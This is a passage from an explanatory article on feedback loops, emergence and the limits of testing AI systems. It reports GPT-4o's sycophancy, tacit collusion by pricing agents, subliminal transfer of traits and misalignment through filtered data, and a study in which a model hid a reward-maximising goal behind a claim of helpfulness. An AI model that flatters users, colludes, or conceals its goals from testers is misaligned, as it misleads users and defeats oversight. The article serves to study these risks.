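The bank retrains its model after every round of loans, so each new prediction equals the last actual rate. If b is 0.5, the prediction goes from 6 to 9, 10.5 and 11.25, and settles at 12. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. The bank's predictions now match its records exactly, although the predictions caused half of the defaults.

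If b is 1.2, the prediction goes from 6 per cent to 13.2, 21.8 and 32.2, and reaches 99 after seven retrainings. It stops rising only because no more than 100 per cent of borrowers can default. At that point the model is stable again and perfectly accurate, because it predicts that everyone will default and everyone does.

The general condition for settling down compares three quantities. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the least curvature the loss has. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

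ε < γ/β

For the bank, which learns one number by squared error, β and γ are equal and ε is b, so the loop settles whenever b is below 1. Perdomo and colleagues also constructed examples showing that the loop may never settle if any one of the theorem's assumptions fails. In the simplest example, a high forecast makes the outcome low, and vice versa. An app that warns of traffic jams could behave like this if drivers avoided every road it warned about. Each retraining would reverse the forecast, and the new forecast would also be wrong.

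*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a modified kind of retraining that prevents large jumps between one model and the next, and lists several other variants. Smaller steps would hold the traffic forecast close to one half, but they would only slow the bank's runaway loop, because every step in that loop goes the same way.

A stable model is not always the best one. Suppose a model forecasts that a coin will land heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the forecast affects the coin, so that the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. Retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where the forecast and the true probability are both 0.75 and the average squared error is 0.1875. The error is lowest, at 0.183, when θ = 1/3. The forecast is then less accurate, at 0.83 against a true probability of 0.77, but the coin is more predictable. A system that took its own influence into account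 could similarly reduce its loss by making people more predictable, which its designers may not want. Ordinary retraining ignores that influence, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which it converges to the model with the highest loss.

### Learning from users: Tay and GPT-4o

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to sound like a young American, on Twitter. The company said Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within a day Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

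The evidence is mixed on whether Tay learned hatred from its users, as people often say it did. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016) reports that users could write "repeat after me" and Tay would post whatever followed, which involves no learning. Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, said the company had made a critical oversight for this specific attack. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay first parroted users and later generated offensive messages of its own. Those messages may have come from learning on Twitter or from earlier training text, but the public accounts give too little technical detail to tell which.

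OpenAI documented a later case much better. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Others concerned fresher data and the model's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

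Changes that each pass a test alone can still fail when combined. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer at −1, users' ratings score it at +2, and the total reward is a weighted average of the two. If one change moves 20 per cent of the weight to signals that behave like the ratings, flattery earns −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, so training still discourages it. If a second change moves another 20 per cent, flattery earns −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, and training encourages it. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it describes its explanation as an early assessment.

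The new model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward used, so it was poorly suited to showing that the ratings were misleading. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

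The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' complaints and OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people used the faulty version even though the company acted quickly.

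OpenAI could repair the model because this loop ran through the company's own training process. The weights stayed fixed between updates, and OpenAI had kept the old ones. If every rating had adjusted the model immediately, there would have been no obvious version to go back to. The quality of the ratings is harder to fix, because users rate an answer within seconds, when flattery is pleasant and the consequences of bad advice have not yet appeared. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

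### Pricing programs that learn against each other

When two learning programs compete, each tries to maximise its own score, which users don't usually do while a chatbot learns from them. Each program is part of the other's environment, and both keep changing. Economists have studied such competition closely because the programs might form a cartel that nobody agreed to.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each sold a product that cost 1 to make, chose one of 15 prices in every round, and remembered only the two prices from the round before. The competitive price is about 1.473. When both sellers charge it, neither can earn more in a single round by changing its own price alone (a Nash equilibrium). A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.925.

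The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table with a value Q(s, a) for every price a it could charge in every situation s, where the situation is the pair of previous prices. With 225 situations and 15 prices, the table has 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updated the entry it had just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (π + δ · max Q(s′, a′))

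Here π is the profit from the round, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the prices a′ available there. The learning rate α was 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ, the weight on future profit, was 0.95. The programs at first chose prices at random, then increasingly chose the price with the highest value in the table. They had no information about the market, no means of communicating and no instruction to cooperate.

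Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by how far the average profit had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of exploration, Δ lay between 70 and 90 per cent. It was 85 per cent in the main experiment, where profits were about 44 per cent higher than under competition. It fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

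#### Is it punishment?

When two sellers both charge 1.78, each earns about 0.323 a round. A seller that cut its price to 1.62 would earn about 0.355 as long as the other did not react. To see what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues took two trained programs and forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price too, from 1.78 to about 1.54 in a typical case, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The first program lost more in the price war than it had gained, and its total profit, with future rounds discounted, was 3 to 4 per cent lower than if it had not cut its price. Such cuts were unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

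Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment, which economists call collusion in the strict sense. Their control experiments supported this interpretation. Profits stayed fairly close to the competitive level when the programs had no memory, and so could not punish, and when they ignored future profit, so that punishment could not deter them.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same high prices and the same response to a forced price cut. They then forced one program to raise its price, which does not harm its rival. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its price, as it had after a forced cut. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations eventually led back to the same prices, so prices were bound to return to their old level after any disturbance.

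They also calculated the most profitable plan against each trained program, allowing for its reactions. A seller following this plan would earn 17.5 per cent more on average than the trained programs did. The programs had not found it because they explored less and less as training went on, and large parts of their tables remained almost untrained. For five pairs trained under conditions closer to the original ones, the average gain was still 10.4 per cent. So the programs' reactions make a single, brief price cut unprofitable, but a seller can still profit from a better-planned one.

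Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They noted that after a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, which would not be expected of a system that simply drifts back to rest. But a table of 225 entries can lower prices and then raise them without containing a rule about punishment, and the response to price rises is hard to explain as a deterrent. The high prices are well established, but the claim that threats sustain them is much weaker than it was in 2020. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes other programs that reached high prices without enough memory to make a threat.

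#### From the simulation to the market

The main objection to drawing conclusions about real markets is that the programs learned very slowly. At typical settings they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares figures of this size with how often petrol stations change prices, which is about once an hour. At that pace, 850,000 rounds would take 97 years. More advanced algorithms learned to collude much faster in the same simulated market, though only in some runs.

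A firm could instead train its program in a simulation and then release it, but the program would face competitors trained elsewhere. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, with learning switched off, the average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues had tried new pairings with learning left on. Profits also dropped sharply, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds, which would take several years if the programs set one price an hour.

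The results also depend on the details of the set-up. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso let the programs choose among 200 prices instead of 15, with the same amount of training, the figure fell from 0.64 to 0.23. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites work in which programs priced competitively if they also updated the values of prices they had not charged, using the profit those prices would have earned. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, mentions a faster learner that exploited a slower one instead of colluding with it. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

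Many German petrol stations began to use pricing software around 2017, providing evidence from a real market. Stephanie Assad and three colleagues found that the software raised margins only where a station had competitors nearby, as *Learning to Charge More* also reports. In places with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. If the software had only estimated demand better, a station without competitors should have gained too, so the pattern suggests weaker competition. It does not show how the programs worked, or whether they had learned to keep prices high or followed a rule about matching a rival. The researchers also had to use changes in how prices moved to infer which stations had adopted the software.

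Language models are appealing as pricing agents, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains, because they need no long training period and can work in many different markets from written instructions. When Sara Fish and two colleagues had them set prices in a similar simulated market, prices again rose above the competitive level. The wording of the instructions strongly influences the results. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) ran pairs of GPT-4o agents for only 300 rounds under two prompts, and reports that the one stressing protection of long-run profit generally leads to higher prices.

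A Q-learning program starts with an empty table or a rough guess, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about price wars and cartels. Its weights do not change during the experiment, and it adapts by reading the record of earlier rounds. High prices may therefore come from what the model learned about business in training. Most of the studies also pair identical or nearly identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that real firms use different models, prompts and information, and that each of these differences might disrupt the coordination.

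### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model on text written by another because this is cheaper than paying people to write it. They can check the text for unwanted content before using it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning, which can defeat this check.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model trains on those sequences, which never mention cats, yet it sometimes acquires the obsession. Asked about its favourite animal, it may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" A person reading the sequences would find nothing to object to, unlike the harmful number sequences in the research on emergent misalignment, which contained visible clues such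 as 666. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) notes that misalignment can also pass from teacher to student this way, to a statistically significant degree.

According to Cloud and colleagues, the number version of the effect requires teacher and student to share a base model, and so to start from the same weights. A little algebra suggests why. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let g(x) list how much the output for an input x changes when each weight increases slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about d · g(x). Gradient descent on that difference changes the student's weights by

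Δw = η · (d · g(x)) · g(x)

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

d · Δw = η · (d · g(x))²

A square is never negative, so imitating the teacher moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it where it was, whatever the input is about. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different list, g′(x), and the square would become a product that can be positive or negative. The argument holds only for small changes and does not predict how much of the trait the student will acquire, but it explains how training on numbers can pass a preference for cats from one copy of a network to another.

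Researchers disagree about what happens inside a language model:

- *Entangled words.* A model represents each possible next word, or word fragment, by a direction in its activations, and it has far more words than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) summarises a proposal by Zur and colleagues that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of seemingly unrelated items, which then turn up more often in the teacher's output.
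- *Points of divergence.* In another account, which *Subliminal Steering* outlines, the signal lies at the few positions in a sequence where teachers with different biases would have continued differently.
- *A hidden steering direction.* The student may learn a direction in its activations that has roughly the same effect as the teacher's instruction.
- *Noise.* *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as if it were a random network, which turns a bias into a meaningless but consistent shift in its output. Only a student with nearly the same internal structure can trace the shift back to the bias.

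The last account also offers a reason why shuffling the numbers within each answer, or paraphrasing the text, destroys the effect. The shuffling result is harder to explain with the simplest version of the entanglement account, because shuffling keeps every number and changes only the order.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* raises a more basic doubt, which is whether the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This form of fine-tuning saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, whose size is set by its rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. However, *Subliminal Steering* cites Feng (2026), who later found the effect at every rank after adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data for each one. This result answers the objection about rank better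 than the one about full fine-tuning.

The condition on shared weights may also have exceptions. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reports evidence that a related effect, "phantom transfer", can occur between different base models. Some researchers attribute this to faint traces of the trait's meaning in the text. If they are right, the filter missed an ordinary clue. For now, a developer who wants to avoid the effect has better reason to choose a teacher with a different base model than to rely on a search of the data.

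### Model collapse

A feedback loop is complete when models train on text that earlier versions produced. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the gradual loss of quality that can follow, which they called "model collapse". They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

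Rare things disappear from the training data first. If a word makes up one in a thousand words of the original text and the next training set has 1,000 words, the chance that it contains the word is about 63 per cent. Once the word is missing from one generation's training set, later generations have nothing to learn it from. The same applies to unusual opinions, rare diseases and small languages.

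Errors in common things also add up. Suppose a model learns the average height of a population from 100 people, with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres between individuals. Its estimate will typically be off by 0.7 centimetres. It then generates 100 imaginary people around that estimate, and the next model learns the average from those alone. Each generation adds an independent error, so after n generations the variance of the estimate is n times that of the first estimate. After 100 generations the typical error is 7 centimetres.

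The result changes if each generation adds its imaginary people to the earlier data instead of replacing them. The new batch in generation i is then only 1/i of the total, so its error counts for 1/i as much, and the variance is multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The typical error after 100 generations is 0.9 centimetres. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the corresponding result for linear regression in 2024, and found in experiments with language models and image generators that accumulating data avoided the collapse they saw when they replaced it. In Shumailov's own experiments, keeping a tenth of the original data had already made the decline much milder.

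The dispute is therefore largely about which arrangement is closer to practice. Full replacement is unrealistic, because new text is added to the internet without deleting the old, and developers keep their earlier datasets. But a company with a fixed training budget cannot use everything, and the human share of what it uses may keep shrinking. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argued that even a small constant share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. That is much less dramatic than the jackrabbit example, though both are called collapse. In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of the term in the literature, some of which conflict, and judged that the most catastrophic predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions.

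Developers also select which model outputs they reuse. They may keep only programs that pass their tests or proofs that a computer has verified, which adds information the model did not have. Selection can correct errors, but it can also amplify whatever the selector favours. A sudden general collapse looks unlikely as long as developers keep human data and check what they add. A slow loss of rare material is more plausible. It is also harder to notice, because rare material barely affects average scores.

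### When the behaviour belongs to the group

The sycophancy of GPT-4o came from a loop that involved many people, but by the time of release it was in the weights of one model. That model would have flattered even a tester who had never used it before, so a suitable test could have found the problem. The high prices set by two Q-learning programs, by contrast, depend on which programs are paired. Each program is a fixed table after training, but the same table sets high prices with one partner and nearly competitive prices with another.

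This suggests a practical test, which is to freeze every member of a group, change who interacts with whom, and see whether the behaviour persists. If it does, researchers can look for it in the individual members; if it vanishes, it depended on the combination of members, and inspecting them one at a time would not have revealed it. The test can be inconclusive when the members have a common origin. Copies of one language model, for example, may coordinate with any other copy because they share habits. To test groups of AI agents, such as those involved in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, developers would need to vary the models as well as the pairings.

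A group can learn something that none of its members is learning. *Global adaptation in networks of selfish components* (Watson, Mills and Buckley, 2011) considers agents that each pursue their own interest and can change how strongly others affect them, for example by choosing whom to deal with. It shows that such agents will adjust their relationships in the way that Hebb's rule adjusts the weights between nerve cells. Agents whose choices regularly suit each other strengthen their connection, and the network of connections comes to store patterns and generalise from them as a neural network does. The group itself is then a system that learns from correlations. Its weights are in the relationships between the agents, so someone who examined only the agents would probably miss them.

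## Whether unplanned behaviour can be foreseen

Freezing the members of a group and changing who deals with whom can show where a behaviour comes from, but only after it has appeared, and developers would prefer to know beforehand. Someone who calls a system unpredictable may mean that nobody predicted its behaviour, that nobody could have done so with the methods available, or that nobody could do so even with unlimited knowledge and computing power. People often support the third claim with examples of behaviour that nobody happened to predict.

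Nobody predicted ChatGPT's goblins, but OpenAI had the tools to list the words that each reward favoured, and a routine list would probably have included "goblin". In 2022, by contrast, developers had no reliable way to predict which new tasks a model ten times larger would manage. Behaviour that is unpredictable even in principle is rarer still. One example is a chatbot that picks among likely words using random numbers from radioactive decay. On the usual reading of quantum physics, nobody can predict its exact words, although anyone with the weights can calculate how probable each one is.

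### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers make a similar distinction between two kinds of emergence. Mark Bedau proposed in 1997 that a property of a whole system is weakly emergent if we can derive it from the parts and their interactions, but only by simulating them step by step. Traffic jams are a common example. David Chalmers calls a property strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from all the facts about the parts. He thinks consciousness may be the only clear case.

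What a neural network learns is not strongly emergent in this sense, because anyone with the weights, the input and any random numbers involved can calculate the output. Some learned behaviour is not even weakly emergent, because it can be predicted faster than by simulating the network. For example, Saxe and colleagues' formula for linear networks gives the order in which a network will learn different regularities. Similarly, a doctor who knew about the ink around skin lesions could have guessed what a network would do with it.

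A simulation, however, covers one input at a time, and developers usually want to know whether any input leads to a dangerous output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word requests, so nobody can run them all. The weights still determine the answer, so this is not strong emergence, but in practice learned behaviour lies somewhere between Bedau's category and Chalmers's. Developers have to rely on samples, mathematical bounds or an understanding of how the network works inside.

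AI researchers use the word more loosely. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), they apply it to surprising or sudden jumps in test scores as models grow, and to any capacity a model was not explicitly trained to have. Neither use implies anything about what could be deduced.

### Abilities that seem to appear at a certain size

The loss of a language model falls smoothly as developers use more computing power to train it, over a range of more than seven orders of magnitude. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that scores on particular tasks often do not follow this trend. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the curve for the smaller models would not predict it.

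One example is a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, while those with 13 billion or more did much better. Google's LaMDA models improved only at 68 billion, so the threshold doesn't depend on the task alone.

Another task, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how a flat curve can mislead experts. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with 540 billion weights and about eight times the computing power, without the design change that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

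### Ten steps in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sudden jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes L steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent. The chance of a completely correct answer is then

accuracy = p^L

For a task with ten steps, steady progress on each step produces something that looks like a leap:

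| Chance of getting one step right | Average number of correct steps | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

On a test of 100 such tasks, a model that gets half the steps right would score zero nine times out of ten, so it would seem to have no ability even though it had already learned a good deal. Pass marks also hide gradual progress. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a hidden score rises smoothly with model size, but the result jumps from 0 to 1 when a test records only whether the score exceeds a threshold.

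Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they counted how many symbols in each answer were wrong, instead of how many answers were perfect, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models turned out to do better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that others had identified there appeared under just two measures, both of which give no credit for a nearly correct answer. (That percentage would be more telling alongside figures for how often BIG-Bench used those two measures.)

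Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the steps of a real task are not independent. For example, a model that has not learned to carry digits will fail at every step that needs carrying. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved among small models whose scores were still near chance. They argued that strict scoring could not explain jumps in scores on simple classification tasks, or why the quality of intermediate steps rose above chance.

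The change from 0.1 to 35 per cent is real for anyone who needs all ten steps to be right, whichever measure researchers prefer. The criticism matters more for foresight, because a developer who had tracked the single steps could have predicted the improvement, provided they knew which task to watch and what its steps were.

### Jumps that remain

By 2026 the dispute was not fully resolved. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, conclude that the choice of measure explains some, but not all, of the reported jumps. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside networks during training. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a study by Du and colleagues in which certain abilities appeared only once a model's loss fell below a particular level, even with continuous measures. That would make loss a better warning sign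 than the number of weights.

Some of the remaining unpredictability is due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a language model with half a billion weights, replaced its last layer with random numbers and trained it again. They did this 80 times with different random seeds. The training data mixed news text with questions from a multiple-choice exam. When 5 per cent of the data were exam questions, most copies scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, the copies split into two groups, one still near zero and the other at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all of them scored around the guessing level or higher. The two groups also appeared in the loss, so strict scoring did not create them.

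Chance differences between training runs can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose the chance that a run learns some skill is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at five successive model sizes. The average over many runs rises steadily, but a developer who trains one model of each size will see some fail and others succeed, perhaps with a single jump. Zhao and colleagues did find a real threshold in experiments on adding long numbers, because the smallest networks never learned the skill, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A forecast therefore has to give a probability, and a small model's success may be stronger evidence that larger models will learn the skill than its failure is that they won't. The evidence comes from small networks and partly randomised ones, because training a very large model 80 times would cost too much.

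Forecasts for individual tasks are still unreliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite a finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks improve with scale in a regular way. Their own experiments suggest that careless work on small models hides some of the regularity in the loss. They saw no trend when they tried four combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each model size, but found an accurate trend when they tried 256. Even a good forecast of the loss may not be enough to predict performance on a task, because *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that models with almost the same loss can perform quite differently. Underspecification would lead one to expect this.

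Fine-tuning can help predict whether slightly more powerful models will have an ability. Barez and colleagues describe work by Charlie Snell and others, who found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, they could predict whether the ability would appear without fine-tuning in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. That is useful for planning the next model, but PaLM's success with word meanings took about eight times the computing power of GPT-3, which is beyond that range.

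### What a clean test result establishes

A developer who cannot forecast a behaviour can still test for it before release. Suppose a model fails independently with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that n tests produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

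The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A higher rate would have produced no failures less than 5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent is not the probability that the model is safe, which also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the tests.

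Such a bound is weak for a product with a huge number of users. A behaviour that occurs once in a million uses has about a 1 per cent chance of turning up in 10,000 tests, but it will occur about 1,000 times in a billion uses. Even if all 10,000 tests are clean, a behaviour could still occur almost 300,000 times in a billion uses. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, gave an example in an interview with Qureshi (2026). If a billion people use ChatGPT each month and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of seriously misaligned behaviour, it will affect a lot of people (about a million, if the chance applies once to each person). About 3,000 clean tests would be enough to rule out a rate that high, but ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about 3 million.

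Developers can feasibly run 3 million tests on a chatbot, but they also have to judge the answers, and they usually use another model for that. If the judge misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. The judge may also raise false alarms. At a true failure rate of one in a million, 3 million answers contain about three failures. A judge that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 will also produce about 3,000 false alarms, which make the real failures hard to find.

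Repeated testing can also make a model look more reliable than it is. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 3/n, and releases the first one that passes n tests. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, so on average one of the 20 will pass, and passing is weak evidence that the version is reliable. Running fresh tests on the chosen version would solve this, but the developer would have to start again after any later change to the weights.

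#### The argument from aviation

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two engineers at NASA, made the classic case against relying on such tests. Software that controls an airliner may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule above, showing this would require running the software for 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer. A thousand computers running at the same time would still need about 340 years.

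They also considered two ways around the problem. One is to measure how quickly the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, and then extrapolate. They found that this still required far too much testing when the target was so low. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, and did so independently, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and proving that the versions fail independently would take as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole system. Voting among neural networks has a similar weakness, because several networks trained on the same X-rays may all rely on the same shortcut.

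Butler and Finelli concluded that statistics alone could not establish such reliability, though the software might still be safe. Aviation engineers also review the design and sometimes prove that parts of it are correct. Both are much harder with a neural network, because nobody has written a readable account of how it is supposed to reach its answers.

### When test conditions differ from use

All these calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of real use. If they are not, they can miss bad behaviour. According to Evans, the model trained on poisonous fish recipes sensibly suggested freelancing when a user wanted to make money quickly, but when a user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry, it suggested something like stealing cargo from ships. A million test questions that didn't mention the sea would not have revealed the problem.

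Even a random sample is an inefficient way to find such a fault. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about fishing and the model gives harmful answers in 8.7 per cent of those, the rate Dubiński and colleagues measured. A random sample of 10,000 conversations then has only about an 8 per cent chance of containing a harmful answer. Asking 50 questions about fishing gives a 99 per cent chance of finding one. Knowing which topic to test matters far more here than the number of tests, and that knowledge has to come from another source, such as a record of the training data.

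Use also changes after release, as people find new tasks for a model, connect it to new software and adapt to its habits. A sample that was representative at first may therefore not remain so. A model may also respond to the test itself. Evans described a study by the AI company Anthropic in which a model sometimes wrote, in the reasoning before its answer, that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible. It then told the user that its goal was to be helpful and harmless, so a tester who read only the answers would have passed it.

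### Forecasting from the worst cases in a sample

Ordinary testing records whether a failure occurred but ignores how close the model came to one. With a language model, researchers can use the next-word probabilities to calculate how likely a particular dangerous answer is, without waiting for the model to give it. Erik Jones and colleagues used this method in 2025 to forecast rare behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, they found that the highest probabilities in a small sample of requests grow predictably with the number of requests. Jones's team could therefore forecast behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to 1,000 times as many requests as the sample contained.

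An invented example shows why the worst case can get worse quickly as the number of requests grows. Suppose that among 100 requests, the one most likely to produce a certain dangerous answer does so with a probability of about 1 in 9 million, and that among 1,000 requests the highest probability is 1 in 3,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −16 and −8. If the logarithm keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the highest probability will be about 2 per cent among 10,000 requests, 14 per cent among 100,000 and 37 per cent among a million. Someone who had collected one answer to each of the first 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

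The method works only if the pattern continues beyond the sample and the later requests come from the same source. A sample without any fishing trips would give a forecast that is too low for the recipe model. Researchers also have to choose the behaviour in advance. They can estimate how often a model will help with chemical weapons because they already worry about that, but nobody would have thought to make a forecast for goblins.

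### Predicting emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a harder test of foresight, because its discoverers found it by accident. Before publishing the result, Betley's group gave other researchers a long list of possible experiments and outcomes, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. This is better evidence than asking people afterwards, when many would say they had expected it. But the survey covered only one set of researchers and one discovery, so it is not enough to judge how well experts predict such results in general.

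Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to predict which questions would draw harmful answers from a misaligned model. They fine-tuned models with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice or insecure code. Another model then scored the answers to hundreds of questions from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). To predict these scores, Zhang and colleagues took the activations that each question had produced before the fine-tuning, measured them along 150 random directions, and fitted a linear formula that turned the measurements into a score.

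The formula explained between 22 and 52 per cent of the variation in scores on questions not used to fit it. Its typical error was 16 to 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 points for guessing the average score every time. So something about how a model processes a question before harmful training indicates how it will answer afterwards.

The formula cannot yet be used to foresee misalignment, because Zhang and colleagues needed scores from the fine-tuned model to fit it. A developer could use it to decide which further questions to test, but not to find out whether a new dataset is safe to train on. Another of their results shows how hard it can be to judge a dataset's safety. They fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, with the answers that got the most votes in one dataset and those that got the fewest in another. The unpopular answers caused more misalignment,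 but the popular ones caused some too.

Barez and colleagues describe a method that comes closer to a forecast. Researchers find the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as flattery or malice, then measure how strongly the proposed training data point in that direction. This can flag a harmful dataset, or single examples in it, before any fine-tuning. Another method predicts later reward hacking from signals recorded during training, such as the reward model's uncertainty and the variety of the answers. Its AUC is 0.82, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both methods require someone to name the unwanted behaviour first.

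Barez and colleagues also warn that nearly all evidence for early warnings inside networks is retrospective. Researchers study a finished model, learn how some ability works, and then find traces of it in copies saved earlier in training. In small networks that learn arithmetic, for example, the mechanism for the correct method grows gradually while the test score stays flat. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had already seen the result. To test such warnings properly, researchers would need to publish their prediction before the ability appears, and few have done so.

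### Must a smarter system be unpredictable?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in 2019 that no improvement in methods will be enough. His claim is that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than themselves, even if they know its goals. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a person could predict every decision of a more intelligent system.
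2. The person could then make the same decisions.
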